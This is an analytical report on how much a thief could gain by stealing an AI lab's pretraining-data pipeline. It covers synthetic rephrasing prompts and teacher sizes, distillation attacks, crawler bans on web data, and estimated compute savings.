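The last prompt calls for a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. Williams designed more than 2,500 buildings, some 2,000 of them in Los Angeles, so a problem about how many were elsewhere would have been enough. SmolLM2 instead generated a question about who Williams was, with a short biography as the solution. In a sample of 10,000 outputs from this prompt, 23% contained no digits, and only 57% of the equations were correct. SmolLM2 was still the best teacher the team tested.

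### Prompts and source pages

For the main comparison of prompts, Niklaus and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters as the teacher. With each prompt, Gemma rewrote pages that Hugging Face's classifier had scored 4 or 5 for educational value. The team then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten text and half original text from the same pages, and averaged its scores over 12 benchmarks.

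| Form of the rewritten text | Where the prompt comes from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problem and solution | Niklaus's team | 15.31 |
| Table and question | Niklaus's team | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | Nemotron-CC | 14.58 |
| Frequently asked questions | Niklaus's team | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | Niklaus's team | 14.30 |
| Continuation of the page | BeyondWeb study | 13.73 |
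| Improved version after written planning | REWIRE | 13.72 |
| Condensed version | Nemotron-CC | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia style | Nemotron-CC | 13.14 |
| List of facts | Nemotron-CC | 13.11 |
| Summary | BeyondWeb study | 13.01 |
| Textbook-style passage | Nemotron-CC | 11.81 |
| No rewriting, high-scoring FineWeb pages only | | 11.82 |
| No rewriting, DCLM-Baseline only | | 13.77 |

All but one of the prompts beat the original pages alone, but only five beat DCLM-Baseline, the filtered web text from DataComp-LM. When a prompt produced too little text, the team repeated it to reach the quota, which probably put summaries and lists at a disadvantage.

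A separate check with 72 training runs suggests that the overall gain is real. Mixing in SmolLM2's tables raised the average by 4.7 to 5.2 points, depending on the size of the trained model, while scores varied between random seeds by less than half a point. Neighbouring prompts in the table often differ by less than this variation between seeds.

Part of the gain may come from text that looks like the tests. SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a given passage, is one of 12 benchmarks but accounts for about three-fifths of the mathematics prompt's lead over DCLM-Baseline. Models trained on the rewritten text did worse than the DCLM-Baseline model on the common-sense tests HellaSwag and PIQA. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend mixing synthetic text with ordinary web text. With tutorials alone, the score fell from 14.30 to 12.32. Scores were highest when 60% to 80% of the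 tokens were synthetic, and even a 10% share did better than DCLM-Baseline.

The original half of the mixture therefore has to be good. The team also turned pages that the classifier had rated 0 or 1 into tutorials. Mixing these tutorials with equally poor original pages led to a score of 9.63. Mixing them with high-scoring pages led to 12.99, better than the 11.82 from high-scoring pages alone. So a thief without a lab's private web pages could make some use of poor public pages, as long as he had a classifier to pick good pages for the other half.

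### BeyondWeb's private recipe

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) makes the strongest claims for unpublished rephrasing methods. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, 40% of them synthetic and the rest from RedPajama, a lightly filtered public corpus. The model trained with DatologyAI's own synthetic text, BeyondWeb, averaged 63.7% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 61.1% for Nemotron-CC's synthetic text, 58.6% for Cosmopedia, 58.4% for a version of WRAP and 56.6% for RedPajama alone. The BeyondWeb model matched the Nemotron-CC model's final score after 66 billion tokens, or 2.7 times as fast.

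DatologyAI made BeyondWeb from a selected part of DataComp-LM's text and its version of WRAP from RedPajama, so better source pages may explain some of BeyondWeb's lead. In a smaller test, with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, rewriting good pages instead of random ones raised the average score from 48.6% to 49.2%. BeyondWeb reached 50.4%, so the company's other methods added about another point.

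The same tests compared synthetic text with more real text. Training twice on the same 10 billion tokens of real text gave 45.5%, and training once on 20 billion gave 46.2%. Replacing half of those 20 billion with a teacher model's continuations of the other half also gave 46.2%. A teacher's output can therefore make up for some missing real text, though DatologyAI notes that the teacher may have added facts from its own, much larger training set.

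Niklaus and colleagues tested two prompts that they attribute to BeyondWeb, for continuations and summaries, and neither did better than DCLM-Baseline. This is weak evidence about BeyondWeb, because DatologyAI had used those prompts as simple comparisons, and its own method beat them by about four points. DatologyAI describes that method only in general terms, as a mix of changes to format, style and structure, and hasn't released the dataset. DatologyAI's earlier post, *Technical Deep-Dive*, lists four things that mattered: varied prompts, varied styles, relevance to the model's later tasks, and the share of rephrased text. According to the 2025 paper, variety becomes critical at around a trillion tokens, where a single strategy brings diminishing returns. A lab's collection of tested prompts would therefore be more useful to a thief planning a long run than a short one.

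### Does a stronger teacher write better text?

The evidence mostly favours small teachers for rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues ran the mathematics prompt on five sizes of Gemma 3 and trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on each set of outputs.

| Size of teacher | Average of 12 benchmarks | SQuAD v2 (reading) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 44.4 | 10.6 |
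| 1 billion | 15.31 | 53.8 | 12.4 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 46.0 | 13.5 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 43.4 | 14.0 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 42.1 | 14.3 |

The team concludes that teachers above 1 billion parameters bring no further benefit for most prompts. Results were similar when it trained a larger model, with 6.2 billion parameters, which scored 16.85 with the 1-billion-parameter teacher, 17.06 with the 12-billion one and 16.69 with the 27-billion one. DatologyAI found that gains level off beyond 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues, who trained over 1,000 models in 2025, found no improvement beyond 8 billion.

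On GSM8K, though, the score rises with every increase in the teacher's size. The average doesn't show this because the smallest adequate teacher did exceptionally well on SQuAD v2, a reading test, which alone added about one point to its average lead over the largest teacher. That lead was only 0.55 points, so without SQuAD v2 the largest teacher would have been slightly ahead. A lab that cares more about mathematics than about this reading test could reasonably choose a bigger teacher.

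Complex prompts also seem to need more capable teachers. REWIRE, a 2025 method for salvaging poor pages, has the teacher write a plan before rewriting. Its developers used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and argued that rewriting poor pages takes a large model. In Niklaus's tests, REWIRE's prompt scored 13.72 with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and 14.58 with the 4-billion-parameter one, but the two larger sizes scored no higher.

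Model family mattered more than size. Averaged over the team's four prompts, SmolLM2 scored 16.55, while five other small models, including versions of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, scored between 14.49 and 15.54. Hugging Face had trained SmolLM2 on rewriting tasks, which probably explains its lead. The team also attributes the weaker results to repetitive output. When it ran the mathematics prompt 10,000 times on each model, 7,619 of Qwen 3's texts began with the same ten characters. Qwen 3 produced only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. However, the correlation between uniformity of output and score was weak, at −0.29.

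Generation probably depends much more on the teacher, since a model can't write down facts it doesn't know or solve problems beyond its ability. Neither study tested this by comparing weak and strong teachers on generation. Niklaus's results for the continuation prompt, which leaves the teacher free to add material, are slight evidence for it. With good source pages, a 12-billion-parameter teacher scored 14.79 and a 1-billion-parameter teacher 13.73, whereas the larger teacher did worse on summaries and lists of questions.

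A strong teacher doesn't guarantee good generated text, though. Cosmopedia's teacher was much larger than SmolLM2, but Cosmopedia scored 10.33 on Niklaus's benchmarks, far below DCLM-Baseline. In the smaller DatologyAI tests, plain summaries that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote of web pages did almost as well as Cosmopedia (46.7% against 47.1%). Cosmopedia dates from 2024, and later teachers are far more capable, particularly at reasoning.

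### What a trillion tokens would cost

Hugging Face used SmolLM2 and the four prompts to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. The work took about 14,700 hours on H100 chips, or 33.1 million tokens per chip-hour. Part of this speed comes from speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. At that rate, one trillion tokens would take

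$$\frac{10^{12}}{33.1 \times 10^{6}} \approx 30{,}000 \text{ chip-hours}$$

This is less than 1% of the chip-hours in Beam's pretraining run, although Reflection AI used newer chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $60,000. Even if half the tokens in a run as long as Beam's were synthetic, generating them would add only about a tenth to the run's chip-hours.

Larger teachers cost far more. The table applies the same calculation to the other rates that Niklaus's team collected.

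| Dataset | Method | Teacher | Tokens per chip-hour | Chip-hours per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | Rephrasing | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 33.1 million | about 30,000 |
| SYNTH | Generation | A fine-tuned model | 20 million | about 50,000 |
| Cosmopedia | Generation | Mixtral 8x7B | under 2.5 million | over 400,000 |
| REWIRE | Rephrasing | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 1.1 million | about 900,000 |

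At REWIRE's rate, generating a trillion tokens would take about a quarter of the chip-hours used to pretrain Beam. This comparison is approximate because the reported figures come from different teams and set-ups.

A thief would not run out of source pages. FinePhrase contains 1.35 billion rewrites, averaging 360 tokens each. At that length, if every page were rewritten with all four prompts, a trillion tokens would need about 700 million pages, a small part of FineWeb.

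### Stolen prompts with an open teacher

A thief could recreate most of a lab's rephrased text without stealing it. A trillion tokens would take up about 3 terabytes at FineWeb's size per token, but the prompts that produced them would fit in a few kilobytes, and small open models could run them cheaply. The result would not match the lab's text word for word, but nothing suggests it would need to.

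Like the quality classifier, the prompts are worth stealing only if they beat the public ones. In Niklaus's comparison, the best and worst prompts were 3.5 points apart with the same teacher and source pages, so the choice of prompt matters. But the best prompts in that comparison are free to download, and Nemotron-CC's are also public. A thief would gain most from a large set of tested prompts and the lab's records of which ones worked for each kind of page.

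Like judge prompts, the prompts used to generate synthetic data could work less well on a different model. A thief who ran them on an open teacher could get repetitive text, as Hugging Face did with Qwen 3. A lab might solve this by training a small model to do the rewriting. If that model were the size of SmolLM2, its weights would take up only a few gigabytes, so a thief could copy it almost as easily as a quality classifier and would not need a matching teacher.

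The thief would lose more on generated text, but open-weight models can already produce much of it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes how JD had DeepSeek V3.2 solve scientific and mathematical problems, then kept only solutions that matched a known answer or the majority of several attempts. JD also turned research papers into graduate-level questions, each with several independent lines of reasoning. Another open-weight model, GLM-4.6, simulated long tasks that use software tools, and an automatic evaluator removed the poor attempts. For general knowledge, JD rewrote web passages in the style of instructions and used question-and-answer prompts modelled on Nemotron-CC.

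Checks like these partly make up for a weak teacher, because a model that solves a problem once in five attempts can still supply a correct solution when the answer is known. They work less well for essays, explanations or software design, where no simple check exists. They also don't help with problems the open teacher never solves, so a lab with a much stronger private teacher would keep an advantage on those problems.

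### Copying the lab's outputs

A thief could also pay to use the lab's own model and collect its outputs. Toner explains that developers call this distillation, which today often means prompting one model for outputs to train another. Companies routinely distill their own models, and researchers distill other companies' models, but copying by competitors is disputed.

In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published information about what they call distillation attacks by Chinese companies. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts. All three American companies consider this a breach of their terms of service. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing in April titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation".

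The interactions that Anthropic reported would produce too little text for a pretraining corpus. If each yielded 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Beam's pretraining run. At 10,000 tokens each, they would total 160 billion, still too little for pretraining but a useful amount of worked reasoning for midtraining or later stages, where developers use much less text. Generating a trillion tokens of short rewrites like FinePhrase's would take about 2.8 billion requests, over 170 times as many as Anthropic counted, and would be much harder to hide.

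Buying the text from a lab's model would also be expensive. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $10 million, compared with about $60,000 for running a small open model. Since larger teachers add little to rephrased text, a thief would have no good reason to pay a lab for it. Paid access would be more useful for hard problems that open models can't solve. If the thief also had the lab's prompts and seed topics, he could request the kind of text the lab made for itself, unless the lab used a teacher model it doesn't sell.

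Toner told the committee that public information doesn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. She thinks it gives at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, because it supplies only one part of a training pipeline. She adds that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, which would be more serious than a breach of contract. Labs can try to block distillation, but stricter controls would probably also affect legitimate customers. Toner therefore favours measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and helping companies monitor misuse.

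## Can the same web pages still be collected?

A thief who wanted to filter web pages with a lab's classifier, or rewrite them with its prompts, would first need the pages. Many sites that Common Crawl used to copy freely now block its crawler, so a copy of the web made today differs from one that a lab made in 2022. How much this hinders the thief depends on which sites now block crawlers and whether the older copies still exist.

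### How websites turn crawlers away

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. Websites usually control crawlers with robots.txt, a text file at the root of the site that lists the parts crawlers may visit. Its rules can apply to every crawler or name a particular one, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot. Compliance is voluntary. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested which crawlers obeyed such rules on websites the researchers ran themselves. CCBot, GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and one of Meta's training crawlers obeyed them, but Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not.

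A site can also block a crawler. The web server, or a service such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, recognises the crawler by its name, internet address or behaviour, then sends back an error message, a CAPTCHA or fake text. CCBot is easy to recognise because it gives its name with every request.

A hosting company can close many sites to a crawler at once in this way. In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) examined the sites in a late-2023 Common Crawl snapshot whose robots.txt files allowed CCBot. About 800,000 of them, 1.68% of all sites in the snapshot, refused it anyway. Nearly two-thirds of these were hosted by Newfold Digital, which blocked CCBot by name, so many of their owners may not have chosen to refuse it. Cloudflare introduced its tools against AI crawlers soon after the snapshot, so the share is probably higher now.

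Crawlers that ignore robots.txt can still collect pages that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, skips, but a lab can also collect more pages than Common Crawl while obeying robots.txt. In *Google's AI advantage*, Palmieri and Hufnagel counted the distinct pages that each crawler fetched through Cloudflare's network over two months around the start of 2026. Google's search crawler, Googlebot, fetched 1.76 times as many as GPTBot and 714 times as many as CCBot. GPTBot therefore fetched about 400 times as many as CCBot, although both obey robots.txt. Much of that gap must come from the size of each crawl rather than from sites refusing crawlers. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, and it published the figures to argue for limits on Google.

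Googlebot has a further advantage because publishers who block it lose their visitors from Google's search results. OpenAI gets past some bans by paying for access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde*, among others, allow OpenAI's crawlers but ban its competitors' (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 2025).

### How many sites restrict crawlers

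Restrictions on crawlers spread quickly after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that website owners could ban GPTBot. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 sites that had supplied text to three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file to trace its rules back to 2016. The team counted a site as restricted if it completely banned at least one of a group of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives.

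Restricted sites supplied about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. By then, they supplied 28% of the tokens from the 2,000 sites that had contributed most to C4. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling, but most crawlers don't take account of such terms.

Liu's team followed a set of consistently popular sites and found that bans increased quickly at first, then slowly. A few sites have since lifted their bans, probably because they signed licensing deals.

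Three newer surveys use different samples. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million sites that Chrome users visit most. *State of Web Access 2026*, from Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, covers 11,100 landing pages. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, covers about 500 publishers. The marketing firm BuzzStream published a fourth figure in January 2026, which appears in Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*.

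| Source | Sample | Crawler banned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024 | Tokens from C4's 2,000 largest sites | At least one of the group | 28% |
| | Same | CCBot | 13.3% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, August–September 2025 | Million most visited sites | CCBot | 9.5% |
| | Same | GPTBot | 10.6% |
| | Thousand most visited sites | GPTBot | 25.2% |
| | 3,668 news outlets | GPTBot | 34.2% |
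| Zyte, 2026 | 11,100 landing pages | CCBot, by name | 7.3% |
| | Same | Any AI crawler, by name | 12.7% |
| | Newspapers | Any AI crawler, by name | 64% |
| IPTC, 2026 | About 500 publishers | CCBot | 41.3% |
| | Same | Any of 63 AI crawlers | 49% |
| Search Engine Journal, January 2026 | Top news sites | Any AI training crawler | 79% |

Most of the spread between surveys comes from which sites they sample. News publishers, which sell text, ban crawlers far more often than shops do, and popular sites ban them more often than obscure ones. The rest comes from what each survey counts. More sites ban at least one of 63 crawlers than ban CCBot specifically, and surveys that measure tokens give large sites more weight.

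Zyte reports that another 27.2% of its sites block all crawlers without naming any. Such a rule would also exclude Googlebot, yet Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4% of the top million sites ban it. Either many of Zyte's sites make an exception for Google, or Zyte counts partial bans as complete ones.

The CCBot figures suggest that a thief who relies on Common Crawl would lose under a tenth of ordinary sites but about four in ten professional publishers. These publishers also tend to be the more careful ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that 55% of the news outlets a media-rating site considers highly factual ban GPTBot, compared with only 4% of those it considers least factual. The highly factual outlets' share of FineWeb's tokens fell from 0.46% in the 2020 text to 0.26% in the 2025 text. Even the earlier share is tiny, so the fall would hardly affect a model's general ability,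 though it could affect what the model learns about recent events.

### Old snapshots

A ban on CCBot applies only to future visits. The snapshots that Common Crawl has already published remain free to download, including pages from sites that have since closed. DataComp-LM's pool, for example, predates the rush of bans. A thief can therefore still download most of the old pages and would mainly miss new ones.

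Publishers have also tried to get their old pages removed. Common Crawl's public list of website owners who have opted out includes the BBC, the *Financial Times* and News Corp, and one trade association's entry covers more than 900 news sites. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that Common Crawl agreed to remove articles published by *The New York Times* and by publishers that a Danish rights group represents. *The Atlantic* found in November 2025 that both sets of articles were still available.

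Removing pages from Common Crawl is difficult partly for technical reasons. Common Crawl says that it responds promptly to removal requests but can't edit its WARC files after publication. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, told *The Atlantic* that the format is meant "to be immutable", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The search page on Common Crawl's website wrongly shows no captures of nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain its articles. *The Atlantic*'s reporter found the same kind of error for more than 1,000 other sites.

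In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it already holds. If a court ordered this, Common Crawl might have to withdraw or rebuild whole files. But FineWeb and similar datasets contain separate copies of much of the text, and Common Crawl can't recall those.

Old snapshots are also incomplete, because the size limit described earlier permanently cut off the ends of long pages and large PDFs. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that stores old copies of websites, could be a substitute source for news, but publishers are limiting its access too. Techdirt's *internet archive* page cites a count by Nieman Lab, a journalism research group, of more than 340 local American news sites that now do so.

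The archive holds a good deal of text that CCBot could no longer collect. For each FineWeb-Edu release since 2015, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 25,000 pages from the million most popular sites. Over 20% of the sampled tokens that Common Crawl gathered before 2024 came from pages that the sites now bar CCBot from collecting. The thief could still train on the old versions but would miss any corrections or new articles.

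### The cost of leaving restricted sites out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the "data compliance gap", the performance a model loses when its developer respects the bans retroactively. They removed from FineWeb-Edu every page from sites whose robots.txt files banned AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. This is lower than Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 20%, probably because it covers all sites instead of only popular ones and dates from seven months earlier.

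Fan's team then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of each version. The training data for a third model also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which cut the remaining text by about 4%.

| Training text | Average of ten general tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb-Edu | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Without restricted sites | 42.8% | 32.0% |
| Without restricted sites or news publishers | 42.6% | 31.8% |

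The model trained without restricted sites scores slightly higher overall only because of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, where it leads by 5.3 points. It trails by 0.3 points over the other nine tests, so the two models are probably equally good at these tasks.

The team found larger differences on specialised knowledge. The model without restricted sites did worse on facts from tables and lists and on deliberately misleading claims. To test single subjects, the team trained a model on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, then trained copies of it on another 100 billion, with or without the restricted pages on one subject. Restoring the medical pages raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding pages on mathematics and science raised the score on those claims by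 1.1 points, so perhaps half of the medical gain there is noise. Restoring the news pages did not help on questions about Reuters articles.

Copies elsewhere on the web probably explain why news matters so little. Fan and colleagues found that documents sharing a run of 50 words or word pieces with an article on the *New York Times* site made up 0.35% of the full corpus and 0.27% after the filtering, often because other sites had republished the articles. A publisher's robots.txt can't prevent this because it covers only the publisher's own site. A lawsuit that three publishers and the novelist Scott Turow filed against Google in July 2026 makes the related claim that Common Crawl had picked up copies of books and articles from pirate sites.

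The experiment provides little evidence about long training runs, because a model that reads 100 billion tokens uses only a small part of FineWeb-Edu, so removing 8% of the corpus can't cause a shortage. A rough calculation suggests that the shortage would be mild even at Beam's scale. If Beam's English web text shrank by 8% and the run stayed the same length, the model would read each page 1.64 times on average instead of 1.51. But losing the best pages would hurt more than losing average ones, and Fan's team leaves open whether larger models would show a wider gap.

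The result applies to a developer who honours every ban, even for pages collected before the ban. A thief would presumably train on the old copies of those pages and so lose less. He would face the full gap only in new text, where the missing share is also likely to grow.

Another problem with new text is that more of it comes from language models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used Hugging Face's educational classifier to score samples from each FineWeb release. The share of tokens that met the FineWeb-Edu cutoff rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. They take this as evidence that the bans have not lowered quality. But the classifier scores pages on how they read, and machine-written explanations can read like school textbooks, so some of the rise could be synthetic text of unknown accuracy. Snapshots from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 contain very little synthetic text, which makes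 them more useful to a thief than their age suggests.

### Using a classifier to choose what to crawl

A thief who ran his own crawler could use a stolen classifier to decide which pages to fetch. Common Crawl gives priority to sites that many others link to, and most of what it collects later fails the quality filters. *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) tests a crawler that chooses pages by classifier score instead. It starts from 10,000 random pages, scores every page they link to with DataComp-LM's fastText classifier, and adds those pages to a queue. It then takes the 10,000 highest-scoring pages from the queue, follows their links, and repeats the process until it has 20 million pages. This works because good pages tend to link to other good pages.

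The team ran the test as a simulation on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index and trained a 411-million-parameter model on each selection. The upper bound was a model trained on pages from the top tenth of the whole index.

| Method | Pages crawled | CORE score as a share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the classifier | 20 million | 95.3% |
| Random order | 20 million | 78.1% |
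| Random order, then keep the best half | 40 million | 87.7% |
| Most-linked pages first | 20 million | 69.5% |
| Most-linked pages first, then keep the best half | 40 million | 83.3% |

By extrapolation, a crawler that favoured the most-linked pages would need about 96 million pages to match the first row, so Craw4LLM needed only 21% as many. That figure understates the downloads needed, because the software has to download a page before it can score it. When Yu and colleagues count every page it visited, the share rises to 48%. The simulation also ignores bans and the pauses that a polite crawler makes between requests.

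Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, proposes a cheaper version that scores a few pages per site. Ostendorff works for the Common Crawl Foundation. He scored 3 million pages from 533,000 sites with ten public classifiers and found that 43% to 62% of the variation in scores lies between sites rather than within them. If $I$ is that share, the reliability of a site's average score from $m$ sampled pages is

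$$R = \frac{mI}{1 + (m-1)I}$$

A value of 1 means the sample ranks the sites perfectly. With $I = 0.5$, one page gives 0.5, three pages give 0.75 and five give 0.83, so the first few pages supply most of the information. In practice the prediction was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between the share of good pages in a three-page sample and the share among the site's other pages.

In Ostendorff's simulations, sampling three pages per site and then fully crawling the best sites collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per download as crawling every site to the same shallow depth. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the crawling budget grew. Favouring well-linked sites barely helped. He trained no models on the collected pages. He also ran the simulations on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so the results don't show how the method would work on the live web.

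He also estimated how many good pages Common Crawl misses. In the snapshot from early 2024, the share of a site's known pages that CCBot had fetched was almost unrelated to the site's quality. If the unfetched pages are as good as the fetched ones, the crawler missed about 58 million good pages whose addresses it already knew. These were concentrated on news publishers and collections of scholarly papers, and some may have been closed to CCBot. At 1,000 tokens per page, they come to 58 billion tokens. Multiplying by the hundred-odd snapshots gives about 6 trillion before deduplication. Still, a lab with its own crawler could have collected many pages that the public archive lacks for reasons other than bans.

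### Does a closing web make stolen code more valuable?

There is a good argument that a stolen pipeline stays valuable as new pages become harder to collect. Everyone can download the same old snapshots, so a developer's advantage depends more on how much good text they can get from them. NVIDIA and Meituan both got more with better extraction and filters, and a lab's private code presumably contains more improvements of this kind. The lab's classifier could also help choose which new pages to crawl, which matters more when each download is harder to get.

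The opposite argument is that the lab's code is adapted to pages the thief can't get. A lab that ran its own crawler before 2023 may hold articles that CCBot never fetched, and since then it has been able to buy access to some sites that ban Common Crawl. The more the lab's corpus depends on such pages, the less of its quality the thief can reproduce by running the code on public pages. The lab's filters may also become less accurate, as MegaMath's classifier did, because the thief's newest text would contain fewer pages from careful publishers and more machine-written pages than the text the lab used to tune them.

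For general ability, the first argument looks stronger at present. Fan's models did equally well without the restricted sites, and a thief can still get old copies of those sites. The second argument is stronger for medicine, where Fan's team found a loss, and for recent events, which no old snapshot covers. It will also get stronger over time. In 2026 the publishers' bans are at most about three years old, so most of what those sites have published predates them. By 2030, a thief who relied on Common Crawl could have nothing newer than 2023 from many of the best news sites, while a lab with licences would have everything up to the day it started training.

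## How much compute and time would a stolen pipeline save?

The best published figure for a private pipeline's advantage is the 1.35x compute gain that Reflection AI measured for its quality classifier over DataComp-LM's 2024 classifier. That gain cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss by about 26% (1 − 1/1.35). Beam's pretraining took roughly 3 to 4 million chip-hours. If the gain applied to the whole run, using the public classifier would have taken another 1.1 to 1.4 million chip-hours, or $4 million to $6 million at an assumed $4 per hour for these newer chips. On the same cluster, the run would have lasted about 30 days instead of 22.

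### From compute to months

Another way to express the gain is the time that general progress in the field would take to deliver it. If a stolen component improves compute efficiency by a factor $g$, and methods as a whole improve by a factor $r$ each year, the equivalent time in months is

$$t = 12\,\frac{\ln g}{\ln r}$$

Commonly cited values of $r$ cluster around 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: a halving of the required compute every eight months, from the research institute Epoch AI; about 4 times a year, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and about 3 times a year, from Gundlach and colleagues. This agreement may be misleading. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collects estimates for pretraining that range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including error bars. His own best guess, which also covers the training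 that follows pretraining, is 10 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | Months for a gain of 1.35 | Months for a gain of 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 times | Better data alone, in a small-scale experiment | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's range | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 3 times | Commonly cited estimates | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 6 times | A faster assumption | 2.0 | 2.6 |
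| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 1.6 | 2.1 |

At a rate of 3, a developer with the public classifier would catch up by waiting 3.3 months for methods of all kinds to improve. A thief would not necessarily finish his model 3.3 months sooner, because without the theft he could also have made up the difference by renting more chips.

### What could break the estimate

The last column includes the 10% gain from Reflection AI's repeat rates (1.35 × 1.10 ≈ 1.49). This assumes the two gains are independent, which nobody has shown. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, both classifiers in the 1.35 comparison already used a schedule that repeats the better tiers more often. The total reaches 1.49 only if that schedule also adds 10% when the public classifier ranks the pages. The public classifier's ranking was almost unrelated to Reflection AI's reference ranking, so repeating its top pages may have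 gained little. If it gained nothing, the total stays at 1.35.

The kind of text matters more, because Reflection AI expected no gain on code and STEM text, which served as controls. Weighting the gain by the 35% share of English web text in Beam's mixture cuts the 3.3 months to a little over one month and the compute saving to about 10%. This correction is crude, but the result is closer to what a company building a programming model would save.

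The estimate also assumes that a gain measured on models of up to 6 billion active parameters holds for larger ones, and that the yearly rate is about right. Ho concedes that one of his estimates of that rate has a weakness, because it treats all labs as having equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic he cites, says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. If the rate is slower, the same stolen file would save more months.

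### How much progress comes from data

A thief who takes only the data pipeline gets none of the lab's improvements to model design or optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training). *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tried to separate the gains from better data from the gains from better model recipes. The team took one public model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, beginning with GPT-2 and a set of web pages linked from Reddit. It trained small models on different combinations of recipe and corpus and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ operations, the most compute tested, better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds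 of the combined gain.

Data improved compute efficiency by 1.51 times a year and model recipes by 1.24 times, which would multiply to 1.87, but the measured joint gain was 1.57. Over six years that is about 15-fold instead of 44-fold. The team still calls the gains mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The experiment didn't combine two data improvements, but the shortfall in the joint gain is a reason to distrust the 1.49 figure too.

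*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reaches a very different result. It attributes 72% of the gain at 2023 compute levels, measured on a log scale, to the change of architecture from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers. Most of the rest came from "Chinchilla rebalancing", which means training smaller models on more text with the same compute. The improvements whose benefit doesn't grow with scale together give less than a 10-fold gain.

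The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because each leaves out most of what the other measures. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the experiment on Patel's site misses the switch to Transformers, the largest change in the other study. It also uses the best model size for every combination, so even the 2019 recipe benefits from Chinchilla rebalancing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* doesn't measure gains from better data. As Ho points out, it also extrapolates from runs of at most $10^{18}$ operations to $10^{23}$. The data experiment's runs were also small, and Beam used over 300,000 times as much compute as the largest of them.

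In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience rather than measurement that better data has improved models far more than most recent algorithmic changes, such as new ways of normalising attention or the Muon optimiser. He makes exceptions for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and for midtraining, but notes that both depend heavily on their datasets. Ho finds the argument plausible, particularly for synthetic data, but isn't sure the numbers support it, because some studies that try to exclude models trained on other models' output still find very fast progress.

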